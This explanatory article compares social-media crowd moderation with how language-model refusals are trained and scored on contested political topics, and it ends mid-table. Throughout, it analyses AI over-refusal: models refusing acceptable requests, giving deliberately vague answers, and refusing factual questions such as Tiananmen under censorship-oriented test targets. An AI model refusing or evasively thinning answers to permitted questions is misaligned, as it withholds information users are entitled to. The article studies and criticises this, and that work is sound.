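# What crowd moderation teaches about calibrating model refusals on contested topics

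## Background: how posts are moderated and how models learn to refuse

Crowd moderation is any system in which many ordinary users flag, rate or annotate content and their combined input affects what others see. Social media platforms have used it for years, long enough for researchers to study which judgments were biased and which the platforms later reversed. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now similarly collect human judgments about a model's replies and use them to teach the model which requests to refuse. Some of those requests involve contested topics, where large political groups disagree about the facts, the values or what people may say.

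A model refuses when it withholds the substance of what a user asked for, whether openly or by evading the question. A platform that takes down too many posts and a model that refuses too many questions may be failing in partly the same way, but the steps of moderation and refusal come in a different order, and different people do the judging. These differences are easiest to see by following a single case through each process.

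### A post on a platform

When a user uploads a video with a caption claiming that a county's election workers are throwing away mail ballots, software usually checks it first. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automatically checks new posts against its rules and says this catches most violating content before anyone complains.

If the video gets through, other users can flag it, that is, report that it breaks a rule or is false. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, report that Reddit users choose one of 14 categories, while X users answer several questions. They also note that some people flag a post because they object to its politics, have a grudge against its author, or have agreed with others to get it taken down.

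The flag puts the video in a queue. On Reddit, where volunteers moderate their own communities, *Think about it like you're a firefighter* describes a single queue that combines user reports with items caught by AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against preset patterns. Meta ranks its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The number of flags is not one of these criteria, although flags may well affect the estimate of likelihood. Meta explains that its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, and too much of it on trivial or plainly acceptable posts. On a large platform, then, a flag mainly alerts moderators to a post rather than counting as a vote on it.

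Software or a person then reviews the post, and software is quickly taking over more of this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors, while people would keep the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. By June, language models had taken over about half of the company's human review requests, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news article. Meta employees have since told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports those complaints and the company's response that its AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finds 10 percent more violations. The complaints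 and the company's figures could both be true, because an average over all violations, most of which have nothing to do with politics, is weak evidence of how the same systems handle a video about ballots.

The video's reviewer has to apply a written rule, and a false claim may not break it. According to the policy summary in *Community Notes*, Meta's explanatory page for users, the company removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm and content likely to contribute directly to interference with political processes. A post giving the wrong election date would seem to qualify. An accusation about discarded ballots is harder to judge, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about it.

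A platform that decides to act can remove the video, attach a warning label, or reduce its reach by ranking it lower in people's feeds. Platforms sometimes reduce a video's reach without telling its author, a practice known as shadow-banning. The people who flagged the video are not always told the outcome. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) found that YouTube showed flaggers only a thank-you message, whereas Facebook let them look up the status of past flags.

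The author can usually appeal, and on Meta's platforms a small number of cases go on to an outside Oversight Board. Shim and Jhaver point out that a flagger who thinks the platform wrongly left the video up has few options or none. Anyone learning from appeal records will therefore find far more about wrongful removals than about wrongful decisions to leave content up.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which began as a pilot on Twitter (now X) in January 2021, adds information to posts. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Newcomers start as raters and earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the status the notes eventually receive, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, sorts each note into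 one of three groups: helpful, not helpful, or in need of more ratings. The general public sees only the helpful ones. A note does not by itself lead X to remove the post, and on Meta's version, launched in 2025, it does not reduce the post's reach either. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI system run by X's own team wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, though human raters still decided which notes were shown.

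### A request to a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an opinion piece arguing that mail voting invites fraud. The reply is mostly determined before the user types the request.

Teaching a model when to refuse starts with a written policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's approach to politics leans toward answering. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists guidelines that no topic is off limits beyond the hard rules and that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. It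 also lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Under those rules the opinion piece looks acceptable, but a request to tailor it to the fears of elderly voters in one swing county might not be.

The Model Spec makes the policy more concrete with short example prompts, often near a difficult boundary, each with a good and a bad reply. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, while the bad one starts by telling the user to think through the ethics. Developers also prepare larger sets of example answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them.

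Next, a rater compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The stored choices are called preference data. For the mail-voting request, one reply might be the finished article and the other a polite paragraph about election security with no article. Raters may be contractors, ordinary users or, increasingly, another language model working from the written policy. An obvious worry is that a rater's own politics could influence a choice like this.

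Developers use the preference data to train a reward model, a second system that scores replies to a prompt by predicting which ones raters would prefer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If raters tended to favor cautious replies on election topics, the chatbot may learn to refuse requests for opinion pieces about voting, even without an explicit rule against them.

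OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not always follow its policies. Training can lag behind a revised policy or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly when the situation changes. Refusals seem especially prone to that last problem. A model trained to refuse requests for election disinformation may have learned little more than to associate the word "fraud" with refusing.

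Many products add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the request or the draft reply and can block it regardless of how the chatbot would have responded. Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the classifier or the chatbot. Engineers can change a classifier's threshold in an afternoon, but changing how the chatbot itself responds generally takes further training.

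Finally, the user can rate the response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This is the closest equivalent to flagging a post, but it doesn't reopen the model's decision. The rating goes to the developer, who may use it in later training or ignore it.

### How far the two processes match

The table sets ordinary moderation beside model refusals, with Community Notes in between because it shares features with both.

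| | Removing a post | Community Notes | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes up for judgment | A published post | A proposed note on a published post | A request and the model's possible replies |
| Who judges | Software, paid reviewers, volunteer moderators | Contributors who rate the note | Policy writers and raters in training; the model and its classifiers in use |
| When | Mostly after publication | After someone writes the note | Mostly before the user asks |
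| What a decision can withhold | The post | The note, while the post stays up | The answer |
| Who can object | The author, by appeal; flaggers rarely | The post's author, once the note appears | The user, by thumbs down or by asking again |

If a platform takes down the ballot video, a second reviewer can watch it and judge whether the first reviewer was wrong. When a model refuses a request, there is no answer to review, so the second reviewer must guess from the request alone how good or harmful an answer would have been. Researchers can partly get around this by giving the same request to other models, or to the same model several times, but the responses are only substitutes for the missing answer.

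A trained refusal also generally has a wider reach than a removal, though the difference is easy to overstate. A removal directly affects one post, while a trained refusal can affect similar requests from any user, including people who never learn that others were refused too. But Meta feeds each reviewer's decision back into its automated systems, so a mistaken removal can help produce more of them, and Meta's contributors can vote to copy a note onto near-identical posts. A trained refusal is also less uniform than a rule, and the user who rewords the request about mail voting may get the article on the second try. Still, restoring a post fully repairs that one removal, while giving one disappointed user an answer doesn't change the model's tendency to refuse.

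Posts are also public, unlike most chatbot conversations. Thousands of strangers can flag the ballot video, and its author's followers may notice if it vanishes. Usually the only person outside the company who sees a refusal is the user who received it, so the complaints that arrive are different. People flag posts to get the platform to act on someone else's speech, so flags mostly push toward restriction. A thumbs down on a refusal pushes toward answering, and it comes from someone who wanted the answer and has every reason to think the request was fine.

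### Three things that can be suppressed

Critics of moderation often ask whether platforms suppress too much, and the answer depends on what is missing.

If the video is genuine and the ballots really did go in the trash, removing the post hides a fact that voters need. Flags, removals and appeals are mainly evidence about this kind of loss.

A withheld note may be a true correction to a false post, in which case the false post circulates unchallenged. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. DiResta, who has since built an AI note writer, supports the consensus requirement in principle and sees this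 outcome as its drawback on intensely partisan subjects.

Most notes get no verdict. Miller and colleagues set aside undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and even then raters had found only 10.4% of human-written notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. That leaves about four in five undecided. Many of these were presumably poor or unnecessary, so they shouldn't all be counted as suppressed. Studies of Community Notes define the suppression rate more narrowly, as the share of helpful notes that never appear, so calculating it requires an independent judgment of which notes were helpful. Some notes are undecided because raters disagree, but many have too few ratings. Among all notes still waiting for a verdict, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that are in effect the minimum for being shown.

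Someone who has seen the ballot video might also ask a chatbot whether the story is true. A refusal can look safe to a rater, perhaps because it does not spread the rumor, but it withholds the correction too.

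## Deciding what counts as a wrong refusal

When a chatbot declines to write an opinion piece on mail voting, nobody can tell from the refusal alone whether it malfunctioned or did what its developer intended. A refusal is wrong if the model should have answered under a stated policy, so counting wrong refusals requires having the policy first. OpenAI gives this as a reason for publishing its Model Spec, because a public target helps people distinguish bugs from intended behavior. The company also argues that smarter models will still need a public target, because intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values.

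OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts a political refusal as bias only when the model declines without a valid justification under the Model Spec. The same refusal could be an error under one company's policy and correct under another's. In a statement in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. A developer can still check whether a model follows a given policy, but a refusal rate means little until the developer specifies which requests the model should have answered.

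### Three kinds of contested question

Some politically contested questions have settled answers. A user might ask whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. It did not, and the model should say so and give the main evidence, including the recounts, audits and court cases. That millions of people reject this answer is a good reason to explain the evidence carefully, but it doesn't justify withholding the answer or presenting the two sides as evenly matched.

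Whether photo identification laws lower turnout is also a factual question, but an open one. Studies have reached different conclusions, and the effect may well depend on the law and the state. The model should report the main findings, explain why they differ and state how uncertain the overall evidence is.

Research can inform the debate over whether people in prison should have the right to vote, for instance by measuring what happens after a state changes its law, but research can't settle how to weigh punishment against citizenship. For a dispute over values like this one, the model should set out the main positions in terms their supporters would recognize. If the user asks for the best case for one side, the model should write that case.

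Askell and colleagues set similar standards for Claude. They ask it to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics, to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. They also consider it a breach of honesty to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

Real requests often mix the three. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political positions. One is about the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico. Some of those costs can be measured, others depend on what a person values, and the word "open" implies a factual claim that the model may need to correct. The model can address all of these in one reply, so refusing the whole question because part of it is disputed would be a mistake.

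People will also disagree about whether a question is one of settled fact or of values. Someone who believes that the 2020 election was stolen, for example, will not accept that its outcome is settled. The developer has to decide based on the evidence. Mistaking a settled fact for a matter of opinion produces false balance, and the model will lecture users if the developer treats a dispute over values as settled.

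None of these categories is a reason to refuse. The model should decline to write text messages that give voters the wrong election date because of the harm the messages would do, even though the date is not in dispute. The instruction "be careful with elections" does not separate harmful requests from disputed topics, so a model trained on it alone could easily refuse the question about turnout.

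### Agreeing on the facts but not on removal

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) used a survey experiment from the summer of 2021 to test whether people disagree about removing posts only because they disagree about what is true. If that were the only reason, better fact-checking would bring them together.

They surveyed 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each respondent saw two false political headlines from a set of 18, one favorable to their own party and one to the other, each with a statement that independent fact-checkers had established that it was false. Respondents then answered whether the platform should remove each headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

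| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it is censorship | 29% | 65% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

The researchers considered three explanations: people might disagree about the facts, protect falsehoods that help their own party, or hold different views about removal itself. They found some evidence that Democrats protected their own party, since they wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favored Republicans but only 64% of those that favored Democrats. Republicans wanted to remove about a third of the headlines whichever party benefited. The gap between the two groups was much larger than either group's favoritism.

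Some respondents didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate. So Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses from people who agreed that the headline was false. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed, and half as likely to call removal censorship. The gap was similar for the eight headlines that members of both parties rated, on average, as about equally false.

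These checks do not fully isolate the disagreement over removal, because Democrats and Republicans who accept a fact-check may differ in other ways. The headlines also mostly attacked politicians, and clicking a button in a survey has no consequences. The partisan positions may not be permanent either. Appel and colleagues cite 2009 research by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats had the stronger preference for protecting free speech.

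Even so, the result is a serious problem for any developer who wants to let raters define the policy. Suppose a developer asked people like these respondents whether to remove a false headline and followed the majority. About 59% would vote to remove it if the pool were 70% Democratic, but only about 45% would if it were 70% Republican. The majority would vote to keep the same headline if Democrats made up less than roughly 46% of the pool.

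People may judge refusals differently from removals. Someone who wants a platform to leave up a stranger's false post might still not want a chatbot to write one. We cannot tell from the study how partisans would divide over such refusals, but it gives little reason to expect that they would agree on them just because they agreed on the facts.

### A threshold for declining

A developer can make part of the disagreement explicit by putting relative costs on the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that answering a request would break the policy, *H* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal. The expected cost of answering is *p* × *H*. Refusing is a mistake only if the request was acceptable, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. The model should decline when

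*pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*

or, after rearranging, when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If the two errors are equally bad, *H* = *R* and the threshold is 1/2, so the model declines only when the request is more likely than not to break the policy. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, *H* = 9*R* and the threshold falls to *R*/(10*R*), or 1/10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *R*, so nobody has to assign either error a dollar value.

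Askell and colleagues describe much the same reasoning in words. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, since its decisions work more like policies than individual choices. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one person in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. If we treat that proportion as *p*, a threshold of one in 1,000 means that a wrong answer is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The threshold for these tasks is above 1/2, which means that a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong answer.

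They also warn Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A rater who does so has in effect set *R* to zero, which lowers the threshold to zero too. By that standard, the model should refuse anything with any chance of breaking the policy.

Several considerations that Askell and colleagues list affect *H*: how severe the harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and whether the information is freely available. Claude is also not the only safeguard against misuse, which lowers the expected harm from a single wrong answer. An opinion piece against mail voting, of a kind that newspapers regularly print, has a low *H* by nearly all these measures. Hundreds of versions, each playing on the fears of a different group of elderly voters, would have a higher *H* and probably a higher *p*.

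The rule has two weak points. First, it needs an accurate *p*. If a classifier assigns a 30% probability to a group of requests of which only 3% break the policy, a threshold of 1/10 will produce far too many refusals. Second, someone has to choose *H* and *R*. Two people can agree that a headline is false and breaks a rule, but if one mostly fears the spread of falsehoods and the other mostly fears censorship, they would set different thresholds, and better estimates of *p* would not resolve their disagreement.

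### When most refusals are wrong

Even when a system has low error rates, most of its refusals can be wrong, because requests that deserve refusal are usually rare. If 200 of 10,000 requests on contested topics break the policy, a system that catches 95% of them and wrongly declines 5% of the rest will make 190 correct refusals and 490 wrong ones.

| | Model declines | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
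| Requests that break the policy | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Acceptable requests | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The system makes the right decision 95% of the time, but 490 of its 680 refusals, or 72%, are of acceptable requests. The two error rates differ because the 5% is a share of acceptable requests and the 72% is a share of refusals. A developer can make the same model look reliable or unreliable by publishing only one of them.

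Whether this system is worth having depends on how bad a wrong answer (*H*) is relative to a wrong refusal (*R*). The system makes 490 wrong refusals and 10 wrong answers, for a total harm of 490*R* + 10*H*. A model that answered everything would make 200 wrong answers and no wrong refusals, for a total of 200*H*. The two totals are equal when a wrong answer is about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If *H* = 9*R*, the total is 580*R* for the system and 1,800*R* for answering everything, so the refusals are well worth it even though most of them are wrong. If *H* = *R*, the totals are 500*R* and 200*R*, and the developer would do better to switch the refusals off.

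The share of refusals that are wrong depends heavily on the invented figure of 200 in 10,000. If half of all contested requests broke the policy, the same system would make 4,750 right refusals and 250 wrong ones, so only 5% of its refusals would be wrong. A test set split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable requests has this same proportion, so its results can look far better than what users experience.

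### Hitting the numbers with a bad target

Governments can set targets too. The US procurement memo M-26-04 sets them for language models that federal agencies buy. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard with numerical limits, took effect on November 1, 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

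The standard calls for two banks of at least 500 test questions each, updated at least once a month. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of 17 risks. The other contains questions that it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs," as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

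The test design has merit because a model that refuses everything that sounds political would fail the second bank. The standard's main text also states that a model should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" information, and answer all others.

The precision is limited, though. In a sample of 300 questions, 5% is 15 questions, and chance could move the result by two or three percentage points. A model with a true refusal rate of 7% on acceptable questions would still pass about one time in ten. The limits also happen to match the error rates in the example above, so if only 2% of real requests deserved refusal, a model that just passed could still be wrong in 72% of its refusals, even by the standard's own definition. Its record with ordinary users might be better if the questions in the second bank are unusually difficult.

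The larger problem is what models are supposed to refuse under the standard. Its first group of risks includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which most developers would also restrict, but it also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the draft of a companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translation's introductory note explains that "safety" in the draft includes censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reached a similar conclusion about a 2024 draft of GB/T 45654, calling political censorship the draft's bottom line.

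If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a refusal is wrong under a policy of answering factual questions, but it counts as correct and raises the model's score if the developer has listed the question as one to refuse. The score measures how closely the model follows the developer's target, so a model can score very well by censoring exactly what the developer wants censored.

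The second bank offers limited protection because a model can answer a question without informing the user. In another test, the standard requires at least 90% of the sampled output to contain none of its 31 listed risks, which include harm to the national image. A model could pass both tests by answering a question about China's political system with an officially acceptable account.

In practice, developers may face more pressure to refuse than to answer. Bit Wise notes that the draft was a recommended standard without legal force and that developers generally ran the tests themselves, but that the authorities also ran their own before approving a model. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to demonstrate a refusal rate of at least 97% on the first bank. A developer who fears losing a license more than annoying a user will set *H* very high relative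 to *R*, whatever the limit on wrong refusals.

### Between answering and refusing

A model often has more options than answering in full or refusing. It can answer and add context, present several views, or help with one part of a request and decline another. OpenAI has trained models to use such options more often. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training based on whether the model's reply is safe, whereas earlier training focused on whether the request looked harmful.

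Two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, illustrate the older approach. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. Under the new method, developers first train the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general enough to avoid enabling harm, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

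In the reinforcement learning that follows, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A flat refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness earns 0.1, while a partial answer that scores 1 and 0.6 earns 0.6. A complete answer that seriously breaks the policy scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows, since an unhelpful refusal no longer earns a high reward.

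Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and had reviewers judge their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so the result does not depend on whether they accept it. In a separate, automatically graded comparison, the new model did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think those failures were probably less severe.

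The prompts in the wider study covered illicit behavior, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not ordinary political questions. Safe completion may not work as well on those. Instructions for a dangerous device become safer when they are more general, but a vague answer about whether fraud decided the 2020 election is no safer than a clear one and may leave the user more confused. Safe completion seems better suited to requests for political action. For example, a model could write an article against mail voting but decline to produce versions aimed at frightened elderly voters.

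The threshold rule can also include a partial reply. Suppose a full wrong answer carries a penalty of 9 and a full wrong refusal a penalty of 1. A partial reply carries a penalty of 1 if the request breaks the policy, because it provides a little of what the policy forbids, and 0.3 if the request was acceptable, because it doesn't fully satisfy the user. With these numbers, answering fully is best when *p* is below about 4%, refusing is best above about 41%, and the partial reply is best in between. The old threshold of 10% falls inside that middle range, so the model now gives partial help with some requests it would have refused and some it would have answered in full.

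That advantage depends on the partial reply being useful. Yuan and colleagues give credit for "indirect" help, including constructive alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but adds explanations and alternatives to the refusals. These are improvements when the model is right to decline. When it should have answered, a developer should still count a courteous suggestion to consult an election office as a wrong refusal, because the user doesn't get the answer.

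Platforms have had intermediate options for longer, and some resemble what a model can do.

| Model's response | Example | Closest measure on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with context | Writes the article, then notes how rare documented mail-ballot fraud is | A warning label or Community Note |
| Several views | Sets out the main positions on voting from prison | No close match, since a platform doesn't write the reply |
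| Partial help | Writes the article but not the targeted versions | Removing one post and leaving up the rest |
| Vague answer | Discusses "concerns on both sides" without answering | Reduced reach without notice |

Labels and added context leave the original content in place, so a mistaken one does less damage than a mistaken removal. They might also attract wider support. Appel and colleagues suggest studying whether partisans could agree on flagging false posts or reducing their reach, though their own experiment tested only removal. Too much context is also a problem, as with the ethics lecture in the Model Spec's tobacco example. Askell and colleagues let users turn off the disclaimer on a persuasive essay if they already understand that it is one-sided.

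Reduced reach is a more troubling precedent for chatbots. Someone whose post is restricted can still see it and may notice that few others do. A user who is openly refused at least knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately thin answer has nothing to compare it with and may assume the model can't do better.

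## What user flags measure

After deciding which requests its model should answer, a developer still has to find out when the model wrongly answers or refuses. The easiest way is to let users report mistakes, as platforms do with flags. How strongly a flag suggests that a post breaks a rule depends on how much more often users flag rule-breaking posts than acceptable ones. If users flag 40% of rule-breaking posts and 2% of acceptable ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a post breaks the rule by 20. If they flag 4% and 2%, a flag only doubles the odds.

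People who flag whatever they dislike lower that ratio. How far it falls depends on the rule, who flags, and how much effort flagging takes.

### Italy's most reported news sites

*Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) starts from a puzzle in data that Facebook released to researchers in 2018. The data covered links shared by at least 20 accounts between January 2017 and June 2018, and recorded whether Facebook had sent each link to outside fact-checkers. Among the most shared Italian links, the ten most reported domains were nine major news outlets and a satirical site.

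| Site | Type | Reports | Traffic (page views per million) | Reports per unit of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Repubblica | National newspaper | 270 | 54 | 5.0 |
| Il Fatto Quotidiano | National newspaper | 85 | 21 | 4.0 |
| Corriere della Sera | National newspaper | 83 | 30 | 2.8 |
| Fanpage | News site | 49 | 5 | 9.8 |
| ANSA | News site | 47 | 12 | 3.9 |
| HuffPost Italy | News site | 40 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
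| Il Messaggero | National newspaper | 34 | 2 | 17.0 |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | National newspaper | 32 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Lercio | Satire | 29 | 3 | 9.7 |
| TGcom24 | News site | 28 | 28 | 1.0 |

Fact-checkers judged the reported news from these sites to be true, apart from Lercio's, which they classified as satire.

Big outlets have more readers, so they would collect more reports even if people flagged at random. But outlets with ten times the traffic received only about 1.6 times as many reports. Dividing reports by traffic doesn't fix the list either, since it puts Il Messaggero, an established newspaper, at the top. Small, unreliable sites may have drawn more reports per reader than any of these outlets, but a top-ten list can't show this.

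### How accurate news collects flags

Coscia and Rossi suspected that people flag a story when it seems untrue or when its politics are far from their own. To see what would follow, they built a simulation in which every user and news source has a political position between −1 and 1, with most near the middle. The simulation assumes that more extreme sources are less truthful. Each source's truthfulness score, *t*, is 1 minus its distance from the political center, give or take 0.05.

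If *d* is the political distance between a user and a story, Coscia and Rossi define the story's acceptability to that user as *t*/*d*. They then convert this into an unacceptability score between 0 and 1, which simplifies to

*u* = *d* / (*t* + *d*)

A user flags the story if *u* is above one threshold, shares it with friends if *u* is below a second, lower threshold, and otherwise just reads it. For example, if a story is completely accurate (*t* = 1) and politically neutral, a user at 0.6 on the political scale has *u* = 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, and flags it if the threshold is 0.3. A user whose politics exactly match those of an extreme source has *d* = 0, so *u* = 0 and the user never flags that source, however inaccurate it is.

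Their smallest example has two sources on opposite sides and seven users. The first source is slightly more truthful than the second (0.55 against 0.45) and has four followers, while the second has one. Suppose users flag stories they score above 0.44 and share those they score below 0.36. All four followers of the first source share its story, which reaches two users closer to the other side, who score it 0.48 and 0.56 and flag it. The second source's only follower shares its story, but the friend who receives it scores it 0.40 and does nothing. The more truthful source ends up with two flags and the less truthful one with none.

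If politics didn't affect the scores, each user's score would be 1 − *t*, and users with a threshold of 0.54 would flag only the less truthful source. Users' tolerance also affects which sources get flagged. With politics included and a flagging threshold of 0.7, the less truthful source gets two flags and the other gets none.

The full simulation had about 16,000 users, most of them friends with people of similar politics, and a few sources with very large followings. Popular, accurate stories spread furthest because many people found them acceptable enough to share. They eventually reached users at the extremes, who would never have followed those outlets and flagged the stories. Extreme stories mostly stayed among people who agreed with them. At the thresholds that best reproduced the relationship between traffic and reports in the Italian data, most flags landed on neutral, truthful stories.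 When Coscia and Rossi let friendships form without regard to politics, flags became a better indicator of false news.

This account of the Italian data is plausible but far from proven. The simulation defines moderate sources as truthful, so it can't test whether they are, and Coscia and Rossi fitted it to a single relationship in a small dataset. Their comparison version, which leaves out politics, also has every user judge truthfulness identically, so it excludes ordinary mistakes. Random errors by a large readership might explain some of the pattern.

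Facebook's software also seems to have screened the reported links before they reached fact-checkers, so raw flags could look different. These reports led to a review rather than a removal, and the fact-checkers cleared La Repubblica. The reports mainly took up the fact-checkers' time, which they could have spent on false stories that nobody in their own circles had flagged.

### Abuse and mild criticism

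People may be much better at recognizing abuse than falsehood. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) describes five preregistered experiments with 310 to 320 Americans each. Participants read 48 invented comments below a news article and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. Half the comments were abusive, such as one calling a party's supporters vermin, and the rest were mildly critical, such as one complaining that the party focused on the wrong issues. In the first four experiments, half the participants saw comments about their own side and half saw the same comments about the other side.

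| Subject | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side shown | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides shown | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

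Participants responded to the content of the comments. In the party experiment, they flagged 47.1% of the abuse and 1.3% of the criticism. They flagged a good deal of abuse even when it was aimed at people they disagreed with.

Enock and colleagues report that participants were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side than abuse aimed at the other. Those figures compare odds (the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging), which makes the bias sound larger than it was. In the experiment with the widest gap, the chance of flagging was 65.4% for abuse aimed at the participant's own side and 53.7% for abuse aimed at the other, so participants were about 22% more likely to flag the former. In the experiment with the narrowest gap, they were about 7% more likely to do so.

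The bias was proportionally much stronger for criticism than for abuse. Participants in the climate experiment flagged criticism of their own side about nine times as often as criticism of the other side. They flagged only a tiny percentage of critical comments, but ordinary political argument contains a lot of criticism. At the rates in the party experiment, critical and abusive comments would receive equal numbers of flags if there were 36 critical comments for every abusive one.

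The bias is hard to assign to the left or the right. In the party experiment, only Republicans showed it, flagging 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of each. In the last abortion experiment, supporters of abortion rights favored their own side when flagging abuse, and opponents favored theirs when flagging criticism.

That last experiment also suggests a partial remedy. When participants saw abuse of both sides in one feed, the gap shrank from nearly 12 percentage points to about 4. These figures come from separate experiments, but a company could easily test whether its own reviewers become more even-handed when they see cases from both sides together.

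These participants were paid, and the researchers had told them to look for offensive comments. In ordinary use, people flag far less. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Even in the experiments, participants left about half the abuse unflagged, so the absence of a flag is poor evidence that a post is acceptable.

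### Partisans who flag accurately

In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues found that the most partisan people produced many more flags than less partisan people, and that these flags were at least as accurate. They explain this by treating accuracy and partisanship as separate motives. People flag false posts favoring either side because they want accuracy, and they also flag the other side's posts, true or false, because they want to hurt that side. Posts that are both false and politically unwelcome should therefore attract the most flags.

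The researchers tested this in late 2022 on 2,380 Americans. Each participant got a page of 80 headlines: 30 false political ones, 30 true political ones and 20 about entertainment. Participants flagged any they believed were false or misleading and had to explain each flag in writing. The researchers measured political motivation from participants' hostility to the other party, the strength of their positions on issues, and their political knowledge.

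| | Less politically motivated half | More politically motivated half |
|---|---|---|
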